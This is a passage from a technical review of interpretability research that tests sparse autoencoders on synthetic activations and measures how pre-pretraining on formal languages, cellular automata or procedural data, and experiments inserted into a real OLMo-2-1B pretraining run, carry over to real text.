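- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the directions are right. It pairs each latent with a different true feature so that the pairs match as well as possible overall, then averages their cosine similarities, ignoring signs.
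- F1 measures whether latents fire at the right times. It treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to it in direction, and combines precision P (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall R (the share of the feature's firings that it detects) as 2PR/(P + R).

For example, suppose a latent fires 100 times, 80 of them correctly, and the feature fires 160 times. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.62.

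### Five known effects

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that their benchmark's results transfer because the benchmark reproduces five effects that researchers had already seen in SAEs on language models.

| Effect in language models | Result on the synthetic data |
|---|---|
| Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing but reconstruct poorly | Best F1 and MCC, with poor reconstruction |
| Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on probing | Best reconstruction, with poor F1 and MCC |
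| Classifiers trained with labels detect concepts better than SAEs | F1 of 0.97 for the classifiers and 0.88 for the best SAE |
| With more active latents, recall rises and precision falls | Same pattern |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well | Nearly the same F1 with 20 or 25 active latents |

The designers already knew about all five effects, and they included correlation and hierarchy because these were known to cause problems for SAEs. Correctly predicting an effect nobody had yet seen in a language model would be stronger evidence.

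The five effects also differ in how surprising they are. Almost any detector that fires more often will have higher recall and lower precision, and a classifier trained on the correct labels should beat a method that never sees them. The results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs are more informative, because the designs could easily have ranked differently on the synthetic data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper in one test, where Matryoshka SAEs still led, but never removed the trees, so it is unclear whether the hierarchy causes that lead. Another synthetic test suggests that the lead depends on the generator. Korznikov and colleagues used 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with no trees and as many latents as features. When firing rates varied widely, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common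 ones, although they explained 71% of the variance in the vectors. TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test, recovered 43%. The missing trees may explain why Matryoshka SAEs didn't lead here, but the features also overlapped more than twice as much as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, and the rarest fired far less often.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the strength of the correlations from zero to 2.5 times the standard setting and found little effect. Stronger correlations generally improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1. However, the generator shrinks correlations that would be too large to be mathematically valid, so the typical correlation at the highest setting is still only about 0.08, much weaker than the links between many words in real text.

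### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains. *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) had already found that these SAEs reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs but did worse on sparse probing, and the synthetic data offered an explanation.

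Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. Matching Pursuit SAEs then reconstructed the vectors better, even though their MCC and F1 fell, while the other SAEs reconstructed them less well. The Matching Pursuit SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to reduce the error.

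For example, suppose two features both fire with strength 5 and have a cosine similarity of 0.15. The first step gives one of them a strength of 5 + 0.15 × 5 = 5.75, which is 0.75 too high. Later steps can reduce this error by activating latents for absent features that happen to point in a suitable direction.

The explanation is the benchmark's main new result. It would be hard to reach with a language model, because nobody can change the overlap alone or check the features in one. But nobody has confirmed the explanation in a language model.

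### Failure and success on easy data

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that activations are sums of features, each with its own direction. The synthetic vectors are built to satisfy this assumption, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model.

The argument requires the synthetic data to be easier than real activations in every way that matters, which is uncertain. Real features are sometimes harder to recover. For example, language models represent months as circles and numbers as helices, which do not fit into single directions. But the generator places its features at random, regardless of which ones fire together, whereas a network trained on correlated words can arrange its features so that interference helps reconstruction. This could make real features easier or harder to recover, depending on the method.

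Having too few latents also causes part of the failure. When Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature strengths, its MCC was only about 0.87. A decoder using the first 4,096 true directions would score 1, but an SAE with too few latents can reduce its error by mixing other features into its directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard this as a problem for SAE designers to solve, because SAEs for real models face it too.

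Success on the synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, Chanin (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to improve scores on the benchmark. Within about two days, it raised the best F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, matching the classifiers trained with labels, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. One of its changes encoded the remaining error and used the result to correct the first set of latents. This change seemed to fail on language models at the strength that worked best on the synthetic data, and at lower strengths noise hid any effect. Chanin suspects that some of the gains are specific to the single synthetic model used. Testing one change properly on language models can cost more than $1,000, so most changes remain unconfirmed.

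### Using the answer key to judge other tests

Synthetic activations can also show whether the indirect tests give higher scores to SAEs with better features. Chanin (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026) built synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and applied them to 35 SAEs with known MCC. The tests were sparse probing, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR). TPP switches off the latents most important for detecting one class, such as a profession, and checks whether other classes can still be detected. SCR starts with a biased classifier, such as one that relies on gender to identify a profession, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the gender latents are switched off.

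The table shows the rank correlation between each test and MCC. Sparse probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and the other tests switched off 10, 100 or 500.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

TPP was uninformative at its usual setting of 10 latents. SCR ranked a perfect SAE, made from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones, which is a serious fault in a quality measure even though SCR looks acceptable at 10 latents.

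The correlations depend on the generator. For SCR with 10 latents, the correlation was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features fired 1.5 times as often. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

Evidence from a real model supports the verdict on TPP and SCR. Chanin trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and repeated the tests throughout training. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell as training continued, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations better. A version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's usual five was the most reliable test overall. But probing uses only the encoder, so an SAE scored just as well after Chanin shuffled its decoder directions.

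The case for the synthetic benchmark is somewhat circular. It rests partly on the benchmark's agreement with SAEBench about Matryoshka SAEs, and SAEBench's overall results include TPP and SCR. The evidence on Matching Pursuit is safer because it comes from sparse probing with a large set of tasks.

### An improvement that appeared in both settings

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, provide the best evidence so far that a gain on the synthetic data can carry over to real data. Their method, BeFOND, adjusts the latents over several steps instead of using a separate encoder. Latents with overlapping directions suppress each other, so once one latent accounts for part of a vector, the others activate less for that part. A second change helps the method learn rare features faster.

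On synthetic data, BeFOND had the highest MCC at every level of overlap tested. The researchers then trained it and several other SAEs on activations from 50 million tokens at one layer of Gemma-2-2B. At the largest size, with 524,288 latents, BeFOND reached 78.9% accuracy on single-latent probing, compared with 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. On RAVEL it scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK, the best standard design with the same training. Both gaps are much larger than the noise Chanin measured by repeating these tests on the same SAE. BeFOND's results also show that a more complex way of choosing latents doesn't have to cause the overfitting seen in Matching Pursuit.

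The evidence covers one layer of one model, and Chanin co-wrote both this paper and the synthetic benchmark. The advantage on probing was smaller with five latents than with one. The synthetic ranking also only partly carried over. BatchTopK beat the Matryoshka SAE on RAVEL, whereas Matryoshka SAEs had led the standard designs in the original synthetic benchmark.

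## Training on synthetic data before and alongside real text

Most cases so far compare two separate models, one trained on artificial data and one on real text. Researchers can also train a single model on artificial data first and then on real text. If the mechanisms it learned first are useful for real text, it should learn from the text faster and still rely on the same parts of the network afterwards. A second design places small controlled experiments inside a normal pretraining run.

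### A first stage and its controls

Training a model briefly on synthetic data before training it on ordinary text is often called pre-pretraining. The model keeps its weights between the two stages, but researchers often replace the token embeddings with random ones because the invented symbols have no counterparts among real tokens.

The basic comparison is with a model trained on the real text from random weights. That model has had slightly less training, so two more controls are useful. One replaces the synthetic data in the first stage with random strings, to test whether extra training of any kind helps. The other replaces it with real text, using the same compute, to test whether synthetic data adds anything that more real text would not.

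In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) measure the benefit of training on artificial data first by how many steps of text each artificial step replaces. Suppose a model normally needs 10,000 steps of text to reach some loss, but only 6,000 after 500 steps on artificial data. Each artificial step then replaces 4,000/500 = 8 steps of text, and total training falls by 35%, from 10,000 steps to 6,500.

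### Brackets before English

Hu and colleagues gave Pythia models with 160 million parameters a first stage on one of four formal languages, then trained them for 10,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text. Three of the languages consist of brackets that must all eventually close:

- 1-Dyck has one type of bracket, as in ((())).
- k-Dyck has 64 types, which must nest properly, as in ([{}]).
- k-Shuffle Dyck has 64 types, and pairs may cross, as in ([{])}.

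In the fourth language, every string is followed by a copy of itself. The researchers expected the best language to be hierarchical and easy for a transformer to learn in a way that extends to longer inputs. By their criteria, 1-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck meet both conditions, because a model only has to count the open brackets of each type. For k-Dyck, it also has to track which bracket opened last.

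The table shows results for each language at its best first-stage length. The controls used 500 steps. The losses have an uncertainty of about 0.016.

| First stage | Final loss on C4 | Steps of text replaced by each step |
|---|---|---|
| k-Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 | 7.2 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 3.6 |
| C4 | 3.754 | 6.7 |
| 1-Dyck | 3.760 | 3.0 |
| None | 3.780 | – |
| Copying | 3.792 | −0.3 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | −6.0 |
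| Random binary strings | 3.810 | −6.6 |

All three bracket languages helped and random strings did harm, so extra training alone does not explain the benefit. A first stage on k-Shuffle Dyck gave lower loss on 99.8% of the test documents than no first stage. But the advantage over a first stage on real text is small compared with the uncertainty. The exchange rate of 6.7 for C4 is also suspiciously high, since an extra step on the same kind of text should replace about one step. Restarting the learning-rate schedule may have helped, or the measure may magnify small differences in loss.

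The results only partly support the theory. k-Dyck did slightly better than 1-Dyck, even though it meets only one of the two conditions and 1-Dyck meets both. On a grammar test in which the model should prefer a correct sentence to an incorrect one, scores rose from 71.0% to at most 71.9%, which is within the uncertainty.

To test whether simple statistics explain the benefit, the researchers made copies of the k-Shuffle Dyck data that kept only the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples. All the copies worked less well than the original, and the single-token copy did worst, so some of the benefit comes from the bracket rule itself.

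In a larger test, a model with 1 billion parameters needed 1.10 billion tokens, including the first stage, to reach the loss that otherwise took 1.63 billion. The paper's headline saving of 33% comes from this test. But 1.63 billion tokens is very little for a model of that size, since a common rule for efficient training is about 20 tokens per parameter, or about 20 billion in this case.

### Are the same heads still in use?

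Faster learning doesn't show that the model kept what it had learned from the brackets, so Hu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that mattered most after the first stage. They used an automatic pruning method to choose half of the heads, such that the model could still predict k-Shuffle Dyck well with only those. They then trained the full model on C4, and afterwards replaced the output of each head that had not been chosen with its average output.

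The model did better on C4 and on grammar with only the chosen heads than with random selections of the same size or with only the heads that pruning had removed. It did not match the full model, so the removed heads had become useful too. Pruning reduced accuracy on word forms more than on syntax and meaning, which fits the idea that the chosen heads mainly handle structure.

This is the most direct evidence in this chapter that a model reuses parts it developed on artificial data. It shows that the heads still matter, but not that they still perform the same function. The random selections matched the chosen heads only in total number. If the pruning favoured layers that are important in any transformer, the chosen heads would have an advantage even without reuse. Comparing them with random selections that have the same number of heads in each layer would rule this out.

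### Cellular automata before web text

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once based on their neighbours' states. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used grids of 12 × 12 cells with ten possible states. The update rule for each sequence was a new small neural network with random weights. Each block of four cells became one token, giving 10⁴ = 10,000 possible tokens. As with Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains, a model can predict the sequence well only by inferring its rule from the context.

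The first stage had 164 million tokens. The table gives the perplexity (lower is better) of models with 1.6 billion parameters after later training on web text, code or mathematical web pages.

| First stage | OpenWebText | CodeParrot (code) | OpenWebMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 1.92 | 8.11 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 1.84 | 7.70 |
| k-Dyck | 14.36 | 1.85 | 7.91 |
| C4 | 14.69 | 1.89 | 8.14 |
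| FineWeb-Edu | 14.66 | 1.89 | 8.16 |

Training on automata first reduced perplexity by 4% to 6%, averaged over four seeds. The benefit persisted in the largest test, in which a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 98 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Its perplexity was about 6% lower than that of a model without the first stage, and it reached that model's final perplexity 1.6 times as fast. These models are small and the runs are short by commercial standards.

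A first stage of 164 million tokens of web text is a weak baseline. The main training on OpenWebText used 9 billion tokens, so the first stage adds less than 2% more text and should change little. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of real text and kept its embeddings. Automata still gave about 5% lower perplexity than FineWeb-Edu.

Gains on reasoning tests were smaller and less consistent. With 32 attempts per question, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On a group of BIG-bench tasks, accuracy rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts but did not rise with one attempt.

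The best automata to train on first depended on the real text that followed. Lee and colleagues measured complexity by how much a standard compression program could shrink the data. Models trained on web text, which compresses to 60–70% of its original size, benefited most from automata whose data compressed to more than 50%. Models trained on the code, which compresses to 32%, benefited most from automata in the 30–40% range. Matching the real text on even this crude statistic therefore seems to matter, although the comparison covers only two kinds of text.

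To find out which parts of the model carry the benefit, the researchers reset different parts to random values before training on text. Resetting the attention weights did the most damage. Before training on text, the models had 22 times as many heads with a significant prefix-matching score as random models. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of random heads would pass, which means roughly a fifth of the heads in the trained models did. This shows that training on automata produces the attention pattern of induction heads, but not that those heads survive training on text.

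In the finished models trained without the synthetic first stage, attention from the last token also reached far back in early layers and stayed closer in later ones, while models trained with that stage showed the opposite pattern. The first stage may have led to a good solution that ordinary pretraining does not find. If so, a mechanism learned from synthetic data can be useful for real text even though models trained only on text don't have it.

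### Attention or MLPs

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied the same question in tiny transformers, most with two layers. They first trained each model on procedural data, their term for the output of simple algorithms. They then kept either all the weights, only the attention weights or only the MLP weights, reset any others, and trained the model on a new task.

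In one task, the model had to recall a value from a list of 30 key-value pairs. Accuracy was 11% from a random start. After a first stage of training on copying, it was 19% when all the weights were kept, 7% when only the MLPs were kept and 99% when only the attention layers were kept. The attention layers had learned something useful for recall, but the MLP weights interfered with it. This might help explain why copying failed as a first stage for Hu and colleagues, who kept the whole model. Copying improved their models' predictions of repeated word lists, even though the overall loss got worse.

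The researchers also combined parts from different models. Attention layers from a model that had learned to remove duplicates, together with MLPs from a model trained on a simple automaton, performed well on all four tasks tested. The evidence that MLPs carry a skill of their own is weaker. On adding numbers with reversed digits, a task where MLPs seemed to help, none of the models that kept only MLPs beat the average randomly initialized model.

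In *Procedural Pretraining*, a larger follow-up, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion from Lee and colleagues about natural language. They found that attention layers carried most of the benefit for code, but MLPs carried more of it for WikiText and C4. After a first stage of only 2.1 million tokens, a model needed 55% of the usual C4 text to reach the same loss, or 42% if it kept only the MLP weights from that stage.

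The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why their results conflict. Jiang and colleagues used far fewer sequences, each at most 128 tokens long, from tasks such as sorting and removing duplicates. Running both kinds of data through the same model and resetting the same parts would help explain the conflict.

### The objection from weight statistics

Useful weights need not contain a mechanism. Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, gave a model with 60 million parameters a first stage on artificial data, then fine-tuned it on six tasks, including summarization and translation between programming languages. They measured how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining this provided:

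share = (score − score from random start) / (score after ordinary pretraining − score from random start)

Learning to remove duplicates from a sequence gave 65% of the benefit. The researchers then replaced the trained weights with random ones that matched only the mean and standard deviation of each group of weights. This destroys any circuit, but it still gave 39% of the benefit, or three fifths of what the trained weights gave.

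Transformers rescale the vectors that enter each attention layer, and the first stage had reduced the scaling factors. Setting them all to the same lower value in an otherwise random model gave 21% of the benefit. A lower factor shrinks both queries and keys. If each shrinks to a fifth, their products shrink to a twenty-fifth, so attention starts out more evenly spread. That could make early training easier without teaching the model anything about sequences.

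Lee and colleagues provide the best answer. Their 400-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 17.83 on OpenWebText when trained from random weights and 16.32 when first trained on automata data. Keeping only simple statistics of the automata-trained weights gave a perplexity of 17.77, recovering about 4% of the gain. Starting weights designed by hand to imitate the attention patterns of trained models recovered even less.

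The amount of training after the synthetic data may explain the difference from the earlier result. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on between 2,700 and 87,000 examples, which leaves a badly scaled model little time to recover, while Lee and colleagues trained on billions of tokens.

The objection still applies to some results. Shinnick and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. The table gives the percent accuracy of the best first stage on each task.

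| Task | Random start | After first stage | After first stage, weights shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall from key-value pairs | 11.3 | 98.9 | 17.2 |
| Addition | 59.1 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| Sorting | 82.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 |
| Predicting a word in TinyStories | 40.2 | 41.6 | 41.1 |

Shuffling removed nearly all of the gain on recall and addition, but about two thirds of the small gain on TinyStories remained. Jiang and colleagues repeated the shuffling test only on algorithmic tasks, so the test doesn't show what caused their savings on C4. They also trained on C4 without the usual warm-up, a period of low learning rates that protects a randomly initialized model from bad early steps. The lack of warm-up alone could have given an advantage to a model with better-scaled weights.

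Even if weight statistics don't explain the benefit of synthetic data, the model may not use the same mechanism on real text, because a precise arrangement of weights could be a good starting point that later training overwrites. The head-pruning test is better evidence of a shared mechanism, since particular heads would have no reason to stay important if the benefit came only from the scale of the weights. Hu and colleagues ran that test on brackets, while the best control for weight statistics comes from work on automata. Running both on the same model would make a much stronger case for a shared mechanism.

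### Ten experiments in one real run

In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens of its usual real pretraining data, with a small part changed. They ran ten experiments at the same time, which together changed 3.7 billion tokens (1.8%), and used the original OLMo-2-1B at the same point in its training as the control. Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment of this kind when they inserted text to try to make induction heads form sooner.

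Most of the experiments replaced some ordinary text with special passages. One added facts about fictional people and things. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm tested the model on these facts and adjusted how often they appeared. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about them correctly. Another experiment added benchmark answers to the training data. Repeating the answers four times raised scores by about 1 point, and repeating them 144 times raised scores by 19 points.

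The experiment on mathematics is the closest to a test of transfer. Ye and colleagues had trained small models only on synthetic school mathematics problems and found that the models could solve problems with more steps than any in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk made such problems 0.09% of their training data. Their model solved these problems much better than the original OLMo and could also solve some longer ones, although this effect was small. The ability appeared only in models with at least 546 million parameters. The finding from purely synthetic training therefore also held in a model trained almost entirely on real text.

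This design removes most of the gap between the proxy and real data. The model, the training recipe and 98% of the text are the same as in a real pretraining run, so researchers don't have to guess whether adding ordinary text would change the result. The inserted passages are still artificial, and the same skill may appear less clearly or less often in real web pages.

### Interference, cost and limits

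Experiments in the same pretraining run could affect each other. They are independent if the distribution of each experiment's outcomes stays the same regardless of which others are present. Checking this directly for ten experiments would take 1,024 runs, one for every combination.

Bordt and Pawelczyk used a test that needed less compute. They briefly trained a saved checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B with about 1% of the data replaced by material from one experiment, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each experiment and once with material from all of them together.

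In a check that the test could detect interference, training on the answers to one science benchmark, ARC-Easy, raised accuracy on the related ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The test detected no significant effect of any of the ten experiments on another. However, a short continuation of training may miss effects that build up over a whole run, and the test was unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim memorization. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same conclusions, which also suggests that interference was small.

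The experiments did little harm to the model. Its validation loss was almost identical to the original's, and it answered 55.15% of 10,000 unrelated benchmark questions correctly, compared with 55.51% for the original model.

The run still takes a lot of compute for a university group. Scaling down Allen-Zhu's figure for an 8-billion-parameter model in proportion to parameters and tokens suggests roughly 1,600 processor hours. Divided among ten experiments, that is about 160 hours each, not much more than the longest runs in the synthetic playground. Sharing the run saves this much compute only if ten experiments are ready at the same time. Correcting a mistake in one of them requires another run, and a single run per model size doesn't show how much results vary between seeds.

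This design doesn't suit experiments that change a large share of the data, because they would alter the model's general behaviour. Two experiments on similar skills could also interfere with each other. Nor can the design show that a property of text is necessary for a mechanism, because the other 98% of the data would still have that property. A matched control, with the property removed from the whole corpus, is better for testing that.

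None of the ten experiments looked for circuits, but the same design could be used to study them. Researchers could insert bracket sequences or recall problems into a real training run, find the heads that handle them, and test whether ordinary text depends on the same heads. Bordt and Pawelczyk have released software for running such experiments from existing OLMo checkpoints, which takes far less compute than pretraining from scratch. However, a model has already formed many of its mechanisms by the checkpoint, so these experiments can show whether it uses those mechanisms on artificial data but not how they first arose.
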